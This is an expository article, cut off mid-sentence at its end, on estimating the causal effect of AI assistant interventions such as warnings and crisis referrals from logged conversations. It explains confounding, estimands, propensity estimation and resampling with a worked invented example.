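# Estimating the Causal Effect of Assistant Interventions from Logged Conversations

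## Logged conversations and the missing comparison

An AI assistant is a program, built around a large language model, that answers what people type to it. Most of its replies do what the person asked, but sometimes it warns that two medicines are dangerous together, points out that a calculation starts from a wrong figure, declines a request, gives the number of a crisis line, or suggests a backup that nobody had mentioned. These proactive or corrective acts are called *interventions*. The companies that run assistants and the legislators who have begun to require some interventions want to know whether they help the people who receive them.

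Logs of past conversations are the most plentiful evidence, but they are difficult to use because the assistant chose when to intervene, presumably in conversations that were already going badly. Statisticians call the study of such problems causal inference. Machine learning researchers call their version *off-policy evaluation*, which means estimating how well one rule for choosing actions would perform using data collected under another.

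*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that take the initiative, counts an act as an intervention only if the user's instruction did not already entail it and the system could have stayed silent or simply done the task. This excludes a reminder that fires at an hour the user set, since the user made the decision, and an escalation that a protocol makes compulsory. The requirement of a real alternative also matters for measurement, because an effect is a difference between two courses of action.

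An assistant can have a lot of choice about whether and when to correct someone. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) compared language models with people as monitors of a student's reasoning on brain teasers. The models stepped in more often (a frequency of 0.94, against 0.74 for people) and much earlier, about a quarter of the way through, while people waited until about three quarters. Both mostly steered the student away from an unproductive line of thought. A log of such conversations might, with luck, help determine whether the early or the late correction left the student better off.

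### What a log holds and what it lacks

Two public logs illustrate what an analyst can expect. WildChat (Zhao et al., 2024) came from free chatbot services whose users agreed to the collection of their transcripts. LMSYS-Chat-1M came from a demonstration site where visitors pick a model from a list. Both contain the messages and some name for the model. *RAW* (2026), a study of refusals by deployed models, describes how their other fields differ. WildChat records the time of each conversation, the exact model version, a scrambled ("hashed") version of the user's internet address, and the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. LMSYS-Chat-1M has no times, user identifiers or temperatures, so an analyst cannot adjust for anything that changed during the months of collection.

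Ratings are scarcer. WildChat's users gave none, so *Worth the Wait?* (2026) could use that log only to see whether people kept talking. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, did have ratings, a thumbs up or down on more than 500,000 interactions with Anthropic's assistant Claude. However, that sample includes only people who chose to rate, and each rating covers a whole conversation, so it can't be attributed to one warning in the middle. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SHARECHAT*, instead gathered 142,808 conversations that users of five assistants had published as links. They consider it an advantage that these users, unlike WildChat's, were not typing under a research agreement. But the sample includes only conversations that someone thought worth sharing, and people perhaps don't post those in which a crisis referral didn't help.

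None of these logs records how likely the assistant was to act as it did. Tang and colleagues recommend including that probability in even a minimal record. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2014), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, use the term "perfect logging" for cases where a system stores the probability at the moment it acts. Without it, an analyst can see that the assistant gave a warning but cannot tell whether it would have done so nine times in ten or once in a thousand.

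The log also doesn't record what users do after the conversation ends. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) asked people what they had done after turning to an AI in a mental health crisis. One respondent, frustrated that the AI mostly kept saying to call a helpline, did not call and went to sleep. Of all respondents, 16% reported simply going to sleep. A transcript can look the same whether the user then called a helpline or went to sleep. Sharma and colleagues, who worked with single transcripts, concede that these often don't show whether users acted on the advice.

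Following users from one conversation to the next would help a little, but the available methods are crude. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) linked WildChat conversations by hashed IP address, after excluding 677,000 conversations from addresses that looked like shared networks. That left about 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million addresses, fewer than 1.5 per supposed user, and the paper presents its results about users with caution. Zhao and colleagues had already noticed that some addresses change in the middle of a conversation.

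No log can include the reply that the assistant did not give, though better record-keeping could fix all the problems above. Dudík and colleagues describe the same limit in advertising, where a website can record whether a visitor clicked on the advertisement it showed, but not whether the visitor would have clicked on another. With interventions, bad suggestions are also easier to detect than missed chances to help. A user may reject a bad suggestion, and the log will record the rejection, but Tang and colleagues point out that when the assistant stays silent, the system cannot observe whether help was needed.

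### Two outcomes for every conversation

Causal inference has a notation for the missing reply. Suppose for now that each conversation contains one point at which the assistant either intervenes or does not. Write $A=1$ if it intervenes and $A=0$ if it does not. Let $X$ stand for what the assistant has before it at that point, chiefly the conversation so far, and let $Y$ be the outcome, with $Y=1$ for a resolved problem and $Y=0$ for an unresolved one. Every conversation then has two *potential outcomes*:

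- $Y(1)$, the outcome that would follow if the assistant intervened;
- $Y(0)$, the outcome that would follow if it carried on without intervening.

The effect of intervening in a conversation is $Y(1)-Y(0)$, where $Y(1)$ is the outcome if the assistant intervenes and $Y(0)$ is the outcome if it does not. A log records only one of the two for each conversation, so analysts instead estimate an average effect over many conversations, and they have more than one average to choose from.

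In *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, Fresh and Shin (2026) adapt this notation to dialogue. They fix the history up to a certain turn, vary only the next message, and treat the conversation as branching there. Everything that happens later in a branch is part of the effect, including the user's irritation at a warning and the assistant's attempts to smooth it over. An analyst who controls for that irritation therefore removes part of the effect.

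A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action for each $X$. Probabilities come in because a language model usually draws its words partly at random, so that the same conversation may receive a warning on one run and none on the next. The *logging policy*, $\pi_0(a\mid x)$, is the rule by which the assistant acted while the log was filling up. The *target policy*, $\pi(a\mid x)$, is the rule whose results one wants to know, for instance "always warn in conversations of this kind". The probability that the logging policy intervenes, given what it saw, is the *propensity*:

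$$e(x)=\Pr(A=1\mid X=x)=\pi_0(1\mid x).$$

A sensible assistant has a higher propensity to intervene where there is more trouble, which biases a simple comparison of conversations with and without an intervention. *Confounding* is the distortion that arises when the reasons for intervening also affect the outcome. Medical researchers have long called this problem confounding by indication, which *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked* defines as the case where the reason for prescribing a drug is itself associated with the outcome. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* gives the example of antidepressants, which can appear to cause suicidal thoughts because the severity of a depression influences both the thoughts and the decision to prescribe. In *Causal Inference*, Hernán and Robins (2024) imagine surgeons who give heart transplants to the sickest patients. Even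 though the operation saves lives, the death rate may be 10% higher among patients who had it than among those who did not.

In logged conversations, the circumstances that prompt a behaviour can also affect the outcome. Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020), in *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies*, studied the logs of a text-based crisis counselling service. An analyst of such logs might notice that good outcomes follow when counsellors write more positively, but a congenial client draws warmer language from a counsellor and may also be easier to satisfy. In their data, naive comparisons often overstated the effect of the counsellor's behaviour. For an assistant's interventions, the error will tend to run the other way, because the interventions look less effective when the assistant is better at finding people in trouble.

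### Three conditions

A log can stand in for an experiment if three conditions hold. Hernán and Robins remark that they are "often heroic".

*Consistency* means that the outcome in the log, after a given action, is the potential outcome that belongs to that action:

$$Y=Y(a)\quad\text{whenever } A=a.$$

The consistency assumption fails when one label covers several different acts. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations in which a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts to one of 17 chatbots. Nearly every first referral named a specific resource such as a crisis line, but only 73% of those replies also asked whether the user was safe. If a log marks all of them as "referral", $Y(1)$ has no single meaning. Fresh and Shin point out that even the same sentence, such as "I understand your concern",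 can come across as sincere after a respectful exchange and as patronising after a string of dismissive replies.

The condition of *no hidden confounding* requires that, among conversations with the same recorded $X$, the assistant's choice has nothing further to do with how the conversation would turn out:

$$\bigl(Y(0),Y(1)\bigr)\perp A\mid X.$$

The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of". Nobody can verify this assumption from the log, because that would require comparing $Y(1)$ in conversations with an intervention against $Y(1)$ in conversations without one, and the latter is never recorded. Collecting more variables makes the assumption more believable but does not test it.

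Fresh and Shin doubt that a recorded history is enough to estimate the effect, since a user's beliefs and temperament shape both the conversation and its result. That doubt seems too strong when the record is complete. If the assistant's choice depends only on chance and on text that the analyst also has, then temperament can influence that choice only through the text. This puts an analyst of AI logs in a better position than one who studies doctors, because doctors see a patient's face and do not write everything down. But complete records are rare. The ratings data of Sharma and colleagues, for example, had every image removed, and a removed image may have prompted a warning.

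*Overlap*, or positivity, means that both actions had a real chance of occurring in every kind of conversation under study:

$$0<e(x)<1\quad\text{for every } x \text{ that occurs.}$$

To evaluate a particular target policy, Dudík and colleagues require only that the logging policy sometimes took every action the target policy might take in the same context: if $\pi(a\mid x)>0$, then $\pi_0(a\mid x)>0$. The chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested show how this condition can fail. All 2,550 conversations contained a referral, and in 2,542 of them it came in the first reply. Those were scripted tests, but a log of real users whose chatbots behaved the same way would contain almost no evidence about how people fare when the first reply to a disclosure of suicidal thoughts has no referral. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts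 to crisis services, so logs from there may continue to lack this comparison, for good reason. The scripted conversations varied more after the user declined help. Eight of the 17 chatbots then immediately dropped the referral in at least half of their conversations.

An analyst can partly check overlap, unlike hidden confounding, by looking for both actions in each group of similar conversations. But Fresh and Shin point out that long conversations are practically unique, so even when every action has a probability above zero, there may be no second conversation to compare with the first. A randomised trial ensures overlap and rules out hidden confounding by design, whereas an analyst using an ordinary log has to argue that both conditions hold.

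### An invented log of 100,000 conversations

Suppose an assistant has held 100,000 conversations, of which 2,000 are high-risk and 98,000 are ordinary, and it can tell which is which before it acts. It intervenes, for example by referring the user to human help, in 40% of the high-risk conversations and 0.1% of the ordinary ones, so the propensity is $e(\text{high-risk})=0.4$ and $e(\text{ordinary})=0.001$. Every user later reports truthfully whether the problem is resolved, which does not happen in real logs. All three conditions hold because the intervention is always the same and, within each class, chance alone decides which conversations receive it.

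| | With intervention | Resolved | Without intervention | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk (2,000) | 800 | 400 (50%) | 1,200 | 480 (40%) |
| Ordinary (98,000) | 98 | 86 (88%) | 97,902 | 88,112 (90%) |
| All (100,000) | 898 | 486 (54%) | 99,102 | 88,592 (89%) |

An analyst who has only the bottom row finds that 54% of problems were resolved where the assistant intervened and 89% where it did not. The assistant chose its 898 conversations for their risk, so this gap of 35 percentage points is not the strong evidence of harm it would be if the assistant had chosen them at random. High-risk conversations make up 89% of those with an intervention and about 1% of those without, and they go badly more often whatever the assistant does. The upper rows compare conversations of similar risk, and there the intervention raises the resolution rate by 10 points in high-risk conversations and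 lowers it by 2 points in ordinary ones.

The size of the gap is no better a guide to the intervention's effect than its direction. Suppose the intervention did nothing, so that 40% of high-risk problems and 90% of ordinary ones were resolved with or without it. The bottom row would then show 45% against 89%, a gap of 44 points. Or suppose the intervention did harm, and 60% of high-risk problems would be resolved without it instead of 40%. It would then lower the resolution rate for high-risk problems by 10 points instead of raising it by 10 as before, but the raw gap would widen by only about a quarter of a point.

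## Which effect is being estimated

In the invented log, the intervention helps in high-risk conversations and does slight harm in ordinary ones, so its average effect depends on which conversations are included. The *estimand* is the exact quantity that an analysis tries to estimate. Greifer and Stuart (2021), in *Choosing the Causal Estimand for Propensity Score Analysis of Observational Studies*, treat choosing an estimand as choosing a population. An analyst who doesn't choose a population may correctly estimate an effect that is irrelevant to the decision at hand.

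### Four quantities from one log

The simplest estimand is the *effect within a group*, which averages over conversations that looked alike before the assistant acted:

$$\tau(x)=\mathbb{E}[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid X=x].$$

In the example it is +10 points for high-risk conversations and −2 points for ordinary ones. (The table's 86 resolved conversations out of 98 are 88%, rounded to a whole conversation.)

The *effect over all conversations*, which textbooks call the average treatment effect, is the average change in outcome if the assistant intervened in every conversation rather than in none:

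$$\mathbb{E}[Y(1)-Y(0)]=0.02\times 10+0.98\times(-2)\approx-1.8\ \text{points}.$$

The *effect where the assistant intervened*, or average treatment effect on the treated, covers only the 898 conversations that received an intervention:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid A=1]=\frac{800\times 10+98\times(-2)}{898}\approx+8.7\ \text{points}.$$

Companies seldom choose between intervening always and never. More often they want to compare a new rule with the present one, and for that they need the *value* of the target policy, which is the average outcome if the assistant followed it:

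$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi(1\mid X)\,Y(1)+\pi(0\mid X)\,Y(0)\bigr].$$

A new policy can change the average outcome only where it changes how often the assistant intervenes. Its gain over the logging policy is therefore

$$V(\pi)-V(\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\pi(1\mid X)-e(X))\,\tau(X)\bigr].$$

Take the rule of intervening in every high-risk conversation and nowhere else. The probability of an intervention rises from 0.4 to 1 in 2% of conversations, which adds $0.02\times0.6\times10=0.12$ points. It falls from 0.001 to 0 in the other 98%, which adds another 0.002. The same formula gives the value of other rules:

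| Target policy | Problems resolved | Change from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Never intervene | 89.00% | −0.08 points |
| Act as in the log | 89.08% | none |
| Intervene in every high-risk conversation and no other | 89.20% | +0.12 points |
| Intervene in every conversation | 87.24% | −1.84 points |

### Why −1.8 and +8.7 are both right

The two averages combine the same group effects with different weights. Ordinary conversations make up 98% of the log but only 11% of the conversations with an intervention. Tian, Yang and Ding (2026), in *Introducing the CP-plot for Causal Inference with Observational Studies*, give an exact expression for the difference:

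$$\mathbb{E}[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid A=1]-\mathbb{E}[Y(1)-Y(0)]=\frac{\operatorname{cov}\{\tau(X),e(X)\}}{\Pr(A=1)}.$$

The covariance is positive when the assistant intervenes more often where intervening does more good. Here it is 0.094 points, and dividing it by the share of conversations with an intervention, 0.00898, gives a difference of about 10.5 points. If the assistant had made its 898 interventions at random, users would have resolved about 16 fewer problems than with no interventions. With the assistant's own choices, they resolved 78 more than with no interventions. The covariance is the difference between these two results, 94 conversations in 100,000.

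Knaus (2020), in *Double Machine Learning based Program Evaluation under Unconfoundedness*, interprets such a difference as a sign that the assignment was better than random. This is a weak standard, which the assistant in the example easily meets even though it did not intervene in 1,200 high-risk conversations where doing so would have helped.

For a proposal to attach the intervention to every conversation, the relevant estimate is −1.8 points. *Planning the Analysis*, a guide from Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science, recommends the effect over all conversations for such universal policies. It describes the effect on the treated as the effect of withholding a treatment from those who would otherwise get it, so a company considering switching the intervention off needs that estimate, +8.7 points. *Demystifying causal inference estimands* (2024) illustrates the distinction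 with a new cancer medicine, whose effect on people with cancer is of much more interest than its effect on everyone in the world.

Switching the intervention off would lower the average outcome by 8.7 points in 0.9% of conversations, or by 0.08 points across all conversations. Epidemiologists call this overall change a population intervention effect. *Causes and consequences of child growth faltering in low-resource settings* defines it as the change in a population's average if everyone's exposure moved to a chosen reference level, which here would be no intervention. The intervention matters a good deal to a small number of users, which a reader who sees only the 0.08 may miss.

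It is harder to decide whether to expand the intervention from a single average. In the conversations where the assistant did not intervene, the average effect of doing so would have been −1.9 points. But the effect in the 1,200 high-risk conversations among them would have averaged +10 points, so expanding the intervention to only those would have helped. A law that requires referrals for users who express suicidal thoughts also applies to one group, so the relevant estimand is the effect within that group.

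Another weakness of the effect where the assistant intervened is that it depends on the logging policy. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) recommends estimating this effect when the treated units in the data are representative of all units ever likely to be treated. A new version of an assistant can easily break that condition. If the assistant in the example began to intervene in 1% of ordinary conversations instead of 0.1%, the effect where it intervened would drop from +8.7 to +3.4 points, even though the intervention's effect in each conversation would stay the same. A difference between two assistants on this number can therefore come from which conversations they intervene in as well as from how well their interventions work.

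Analysts can also estimate an effect they did not choose. They often adjust for risk by regressing the outcome on the intervention and an indicator for the risk class. Tian and colleagues explain that, for groups like these, the regression coefficient weights each group by its size times $e(x)(1-e(x))$, so groups in which the assistant intervened about half the time count most. In the example, the coefficient would be about +8 points. This is close to the effect in conversations where the assistant intervened, but an analyst who reported it as the effect over all conversations would get the sign wrong.

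All these averages give a resolved crisis and a resolved spreadsheet error equal weight. If the assistant intervened in every conversation instead of none, users would resolve 200 more high-risk problems and 1,960 fewer ordinary ones. Someone who values resolving one high-risk problem as much as ten ordinary ones would see this as a slight gain. The choice of weight is a value judgement and can't be estimated from the log.

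### What exactly varies in a conversation

The calculations so far assume a single moment at which the assistant either intervenes or doesn't. Real conversations have many such moments, and users help determine what happens at each. Fresh and Shin distinguish five things whose effects a researcher might want to estimate. They write mainly about chatbot experiments and warn that using logs requires additional assumptions.

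The effect of *assignment to a condition* is the easiest to estimate. For example, a company might switch warnings on for some users and off for others. The assignment must meet the three conditions for using a log, which randomisation helps to ensure, and one user's setting must not affect another user's outcome. The result is the effect of having warnings switched on, whether or not the assistant ever warned the user.

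The *conversational policy* is the whole rule the assistant uses to turn a history into a reply. Fresh and Shin require the same four conditions to estimate its effect, and they also require that the policy stay the same from user to user and not change in response to other people's conversations. A log that spans a model update contains at least two policies. A company learns the effect of a policy when it deploys one system instead of another, but that effect is an average over very different conversations and doesn't show which part of the system caused it.

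For the *opening message*, the four conditions apply to the message itself. They are plausible when the chatbot speaks first and its words are chosen at random. But users of an ordinary assistant type first, so even the assistant's first reply depends on who they are and what they want. Fresh and Shin expect the conditions to fail in that case. Such a reply is better treated as a *message within a conversation*. The intervention in the running example is also of this kind.

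For a message within a conversation, the three conditions for using a log apply with the history up to that point in place of $X$. The effect includes any changes the message causes in later turns, so an analyst who also wants to hold the assistant's later behaviour fixed needs a different estimand, such as the "blip" effects used with repeated randomisation.

The *realised conversation* is the entire transcript. Estimating its effect requires assuming that which conversation a user has is unrelated to how that user would fare after any given conversation. This assumption is hardly ever credible, because the user writes half of the transcript.

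Fresh and Shin illustrate the difficulty with an imagined experiment on whether civil political talk changes people's view of democratic institutions. Each participant is randomly assigned to a chatbot instructed to be either civil or uncivil. A 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll both get the uncivil chatbot, which opens both conversations the same way. The therapist soon steers the exchange towards courtesy, while the troll answers with an insult and the hostility escalates. Someone who read only the transcripts would rate the therapist's conversation as fairly civil and the troll's as extremely uncivil.

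Comparing participants by assigned chatbot remains valid because random assignment made the groups alike. This comparison measures the effect of the instructions, including cases like the therapist's, where they produced little incivility. If the researcher instead sorts the transcripts by how uncivil they turned out, the therapist is grouped with the participants who had civil conversations. Those participants presumably already differed from the ones who had uncivil conversations in their opinion of democratic institutions, and the researcher would mistake that difference for an effect of civility. Random assignment doesn't prevent this error, because the researcher randomised only the chatbot's instructions.

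An analyst of logs would make the same mistake by counting the warnings in each conversation and comparing conversations that had many with those that had few. Users who dismiss a first warning are likely to get a second. Fresh and Shin point out that adding up exposure over a conversation carries over any confounding at each turn.

### One label, many texts

Even a single warning is hard to define as a treatment. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) discusses experiments in which people read descriptions of a political candidate, which can mention or omit military service in many ways. Likewise, an assistant can warn about two medicines gently or sternly, and an assistant that doesn't warn may answer in full, answer vaguely or change the subject. Warnings can also differ in timing. *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026) cites a proposal by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele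 to regard different starting times as versions of a treatment. Under that proposal, a warning in the second turn and one in the ninth would be two versions of the same treatment.

One way to deal with versions is to assume that they all lead to the same outcome, an assumption known as treatment-variation irrelevance. For warnings it seems unlikely to hold. A weaker approach, which *Constructed measures and causal inference* (2020) sets out, accepts that the label stands for a "compound treatment" with several versions. If $K$ is the version that the assistant used, and if its choice of version is also free of hidden confounding, then

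$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid A=1,X=x]=\sum_k \Pr(K=k\mid A=1,X=x)\;\mathbb{E}[Y(k)\mid X=x].$$

The analyst therefore estimates an average over the versions, weighted by how often the assistant used each one. Suppose that half of the 800 high-risk interventions in the example had been gentle and half stern, and that users resolved 60% of their problems after a gentle one and 40% after a stern one. The overall rate would still be 50% and the effect +10 points, but that effect would be the average of +20 points for gentle interventions and zero for stern ones. If an update made every intervention stern, the effect would fall to zero, but the label in the log would not change. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* (2019) limits such an estimate to settings with the same mix of versions as the data.

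Researchers often want to know the effect of one feature of a text, such as how firm a warning is. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) distinguishes the effect of changing only that feature from the effect of assigning a label, which may change other attributes too. Firm warnings may also be longer and more specific. The combined effect is enough for a company that will deploy warnings just as the model writes them, since its users will receive all these attributes together. A designer who wants to know whether firmness itself helps has to separate it from length and detail, which randomising complete messages would not do.

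Zhang, Wang and Dhillon (2024), in *Causal Inference for Human-Language Model Collaboration*, propose an estimand for features of this kind. They study people who edit text that a language model has suggested, so the treatment is the human's edit, but an analyst could apply the idea to an assistant's replies. They explain that the average effect of an exact text is a poor estimand. Most sequences of words have no chance of occurring, so overlap fails. The effect would also be of little use, because an edit such as "the prince proposed to the princess" makes no sense in an article about animals. Another approach averages over pairs of replies that the assistant might have given.

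Their solution is to replace the text at each turn $t$ with a number or short list of numbers, $s_t$, that describes its style relative to the text it responds to, for example how much more formal it is. The expected outcome for a given style is an average over all the texts that have that style in that context. The *incremental stylistic effect* is the rate at which the outcome changes as every turn shifts slightly in the same direction:

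$$\text{ISE}=\lim_{\delta\to0}\frac{\mathbb{E}[Y(s_1+\delta,\dots,s_T+\delta)]-\mathbb{E}[Y(s_1,\dots,s_T)]}{\delta}.$$

Estimating the effect of a style requires overlap for styles rather than exact texts, and no hidden confounding at any turn. Zhang, Wang and Dhillon argue that this overlap is easier to achieve because a writer can make any text more formal, whatever the context. This may be too optimistic for interventions, since an assistant will probably never give a crisis referral in a joking style.

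They tested the method on three collections of text, arranged so that a confounder was associated with one outcome in the training set and the opposite outcome in the test set. Adjusting for the confounder and using learned styles reduced prediction error on the test sets by a third or more, for instance from 0.353 to 0.219 in a collection of collaborative writing. The results are encouraging, but ChatGPT both rewrote the texts for the comparison and judged their outcomes. The estimand also isn't suited to every question about interventions. For warnings, it is the benefit of making them a little firmer, but a company deciding whether to warn at all needs to know the effect of giving a warning.

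### What happens after the intervention

The intervention may change a conversation's length and tone, so comparing only complete transcripts of similar length or tone can distort the estimated effect. IQSS advises adjusting only for variables that the treatment could not have affected.

Suppose that in the example's high-risk conversations, the intervention works by keeping people talking. Of the 800 conversations with an intervention, 600 run long and 200 end soon, and users resolve their problems in 360 of the long ones and 40 of the short ones. Of the 1,200 without one, 600 run long and 600 end soon, with 360 and 120 resolved. The totals match the original table, so the effect is still +10 points. But with or without the intervention, the resolution rate is 60% among long conversations and 20% among short ones. An analyst who adjusts for length would conclude that the intervention does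 nothing, because the adjustment removes the benefit of keeping people talking.

Adjusting for length can also make a helpful intervention look harmful. Suppose now that the intervention raises every user's chance of success by 10 percentage points, regardless of conversation length. Half of the users would have a long conversation either way, and 60% of them would succeed without the intervention. A quarter have a long conversation only if the assistant intervenes, and a quarter never do. In both of these quarters, 20% would succeed without the intervention. Long conversations without an intervention therefore have a success rate of 60%. Those with one have a rate of only 57%, because they also include the users who stayed only because the assistant intervened, and these users are less likely to succeed.

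A variable can contain information from after the decision point without this being obvious. If a classifier reads the whole transcript to score a conversation's risk, a crisis referral may itself raise the score. The analyst should compute risk scores, topics and summaries only from the text before the decision point.

With more than one decision point, the same event can come after one intervention and before another. A user's irritated reply to a first warning is a consequence of that warning, and it may also lead the assistant to give or withhold a second. The analyst has to account for the irritation when estimating the effect of the second warning but must not hold it fixed when estimating the effect of the first. The *g-formula*, which Zhang, Wang and Dhillon use in a more general form, meets both demands. For two decisions $a_1$ and $a_2$, with $L$ standing for what the user writes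 between them,

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(a_1,a_2)\mid X=x]=\sum_{l}\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x,a_1,l,a_2]\;\Pr(L=l\mid x,a_1).$$

The first factor compares conversations with the same intermediate reply $l$. The second weights each reply by how often it follows the first decision $a_1$, so if a first warning irritates more users, that irritation counts as part of the warning's effect.

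## Finding the probability that the assistant would intervene

In the invented log, the assistant intervenes in 40% of high-risk conversations and 0.1% of ordinary ones. With a real log, the analyst has to find these propensities before using any method that divides by them. Errors in small propensities have a large effect on the result. Mistaking 0.1% for 1%, for example, makes a conversation count a tenth as much as it should. The system may have stored the probability when it acted. Otherwise, the analyst can try to compute it from the model's word probabilities, run the model again on the saved conversation, or fit a statistical model to the log.

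### A probability recorded by a trigger

In some products, a separate program called a *trigger* determines whether the assistant intervenes. Suppose a classifier scores each conversation for risk, and the trigger then adds a referral with a probability that depends on the score. If the system stores that probability, the analyst knows exactly how likely a referral was and doesn't need to understand how the classifier works.

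The stored number has to be the probability of acting, which a risk score usually isn't. If the trigger fires whenever the score exceeds 0.5, it is certain to fire at a score of 0.7. The language model may also refer people to help without the trigger. If the trigger fires with probability $p$, and the model left to itself would include a referral with probability $q$, the propensity is

$$e(x)=p+(1-p)\,q.$$

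With $p=0.25$ and $q=0.2$, this comes to 0.4, the figure for high-risk conversations in the example. The system stored only the 0.25. An analyst could instead use 0.25 to study the effect of the trigger alone, but one in five replies in the comparison group would then also contain a referral.

### The probability of a reply and the probability of an intervention

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token before it picks one. The probability of a whole reply $r=(r_1,\dots,r_n)$ is the product of these:

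$$\pi_0(r\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\Pr(r_t\mid x,r_1,\dots,r_{t-1}).$$

The product of the token probabilities is the probability of one exact wording. If a referral has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, its wording has a probability of about one in five billion. The assistant would almost never repeat that wording, even in a conversation where it was certain to refer the user to help. The product is useless as a propensity because it measures how unusual the phrasing was.

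What the analyst needs is the total probability of all replies that contain an intervention. If $I$ is the set of such replies,

$$e(x)=\sum_{r\in I}\pi_0(r\mid x).$$

The probability that the assistant would intervene is the sum of the probabilities of all the replies that count as interventions. This sum can easily be 0.4 even though each reply's probability is tiny. There are too many possible replies to list, but an analyst can estimate the sum by sampling replies and counting the fraction that are interventions.

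Token probabilities give the propensity directly if the assistant makes its decision in a single token, for instance by starting each reply with a hidden label, "refer" or "continue". Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, a study of how to compare language models, count short outputs and choices between tools among the few cases where evaluation from logs may remain workable. Even a single-token decision is harder to handle if the model reasons in writing before it replies. Once the reasoning has concluded that the user needs help, "refer" may have a probability of 0.99, but in another run the reasoning might have reached the opposite conclusion. The propensity is the average probability of "refer" over all the reasoning that the model might have produced.

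Token probabilities recovered after the fact can also be unreliable. Landesberg and Narayan took replies to 4,961 prompts and compared their probabilities under two set-ups that were meant to be identical, with the same model and instructions. Every ratio should have been 1, so after weighting by the ratios, the *effective sample size* (the number of equally weighted observations that would be about as informative) should have equalled the actual number of observations. It was 26% of that number. They suspect rounding, mismatches in how the text was split into tokens, and inconsistencies in the service that ran the model. Even small discrepancies matter because, as *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) explains, they multiply over a reply. An error of 1% per token, always in the same direction, grows to a factor of about seven over 200 tokens.

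People outside the AI companies often cannot get these probabilities. Landesberg and Narayan report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not let customers score a given reply with their chat models. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message returned for requesting token probabilities from reasoning models.

### Running the assistant again

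An analyst who can still run the assistant can restore a saved conversation, generate new replies and count how many contain an intervention. In the example, the true probability of an intervention in a high-risk conversation is 40%, and 100 new replies estimate it with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. In an ordinary conversation the probability is 0.1%, so the chance that none of the 100 replies contains an intervention, which makes the estimate zero, is $0.999^{100}$, or about 90%.

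| True propensity | Chance of no intervention in 100 replies | Replies needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | practically none | 6 |
| 10% | 0.003% | 29 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |

An estimate of zero is most harmful in the 98 ordinary conversations where the assistant did intervene, because it implies that the intervention was impossible. Counting the logged reply as one more draw removes the zero but leaves most of the error. The estimate can then never fall below 1 in 101, and its inverse averages about 96 in these conversations when it should be 1,000.

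*Inverse sampling*, a technique from the 1940s, avoids this bias. The analyst keeps generating replies until the logged action has come up a fixed number of times, $r$. If that takes $T$ replies, the expected value of $T/r$ is exactly $1/P$, where $P$ is the probability of the logged action. With $r=5$, an ordinary conversation with an intervention needs about 5,000 replies, and one without needs about five. The whole log would take about a million replies, half of them for those 98 conversations. Each estimate would still have a standard error of about 45% of the true value when $P$ is small.

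Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much models' responses to the same request vary from run to run. He sent 876 harmful requests to four fairly small open models and had another model label each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At a temperature of 1, between 13% and 24% of the requests, depending on the model, received different labels across five runs. The other requests received the same label in all five runs, but five runs can easily miss a less common response. If a model refuses a request one time in ten, five runs will contain no refusal 59% of the time.

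The variation also depended heavily on the subject. In the one model that Larsen analysed by topic, replies to requests for copyrighted text varied most over 20 runs, while replies to 15 requests about self-harm hardly varied. If crisis referrals follow the same pattern, resampled replies will vary least where evidence about the referrals' effect would be most valuable.

### Fitting a classifier to the log

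When the model is no longer available, the analyst can estimate the probability of intervention from the log by fitting a classifier that predicts, from the conversation so far, whether the assistant intervened. Lee and Paik (2024), in *Doubly-Robust Off-Policy Evaluation with Estimated Logging Policy*, do this by maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the logged actions most probable. If the classifier is *correctly specified*, meaning that some setting of its parameters reproduces the logging policy exactly, the estimated probabilities approach the true ones as the log grows. The estimator that Lee and Paik build on these probabilities is then at least as precise as existing methods in large samples.

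In the running example, a correctly specified classifier needs only the risk class as input. It estimates a propensity of 98/98,000 for ordinary conversations, with a standard error of about a tenth of that value. Matching this precision by resampling would take about 100,000 replies to a single conversation. The classifier needs far fewer replies per conversation because it treats all ordinary conversations as alike, which is true in the example by construction. In a real log, treating them as alike may hide the differences that led the assistant to intervene.

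A classifier that leaves out the risk class assigns every conversation a propensity of 0.9%, which is nine times too high for ordinary conversations and about 45 times too low for high-risk ones.

### Storing a reply that the user did not see

A method proposed in 2026 doesn't require knowing why the assistant intervenes more with some users than with others. For each user, the system stores at least one reply that it could have shown but didn't, along with that reply's probability relative to the one shown. These records are called *logged counterfactual exposures*.

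In the simplest version, the assistant drafts two replies to the same conversation, and a fair coin flip determines which one the user sees. The analyst sets $V=1$ if the reply shown contains an intervention and $V=0$ if not, and sets $V^N$ the same way for the unseen reply. The analyst drops pairs where $V=V^N$, because the coin flip made no difference to whether the user received an intervention. Each remaining conversation is a randomised experiment with one participant.

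One participant cannot reveal an effect, but the coin makes the users who saw the intervention comparable, as a group, with those who saw the alternative. The average effect among the pairs that differ is therefore

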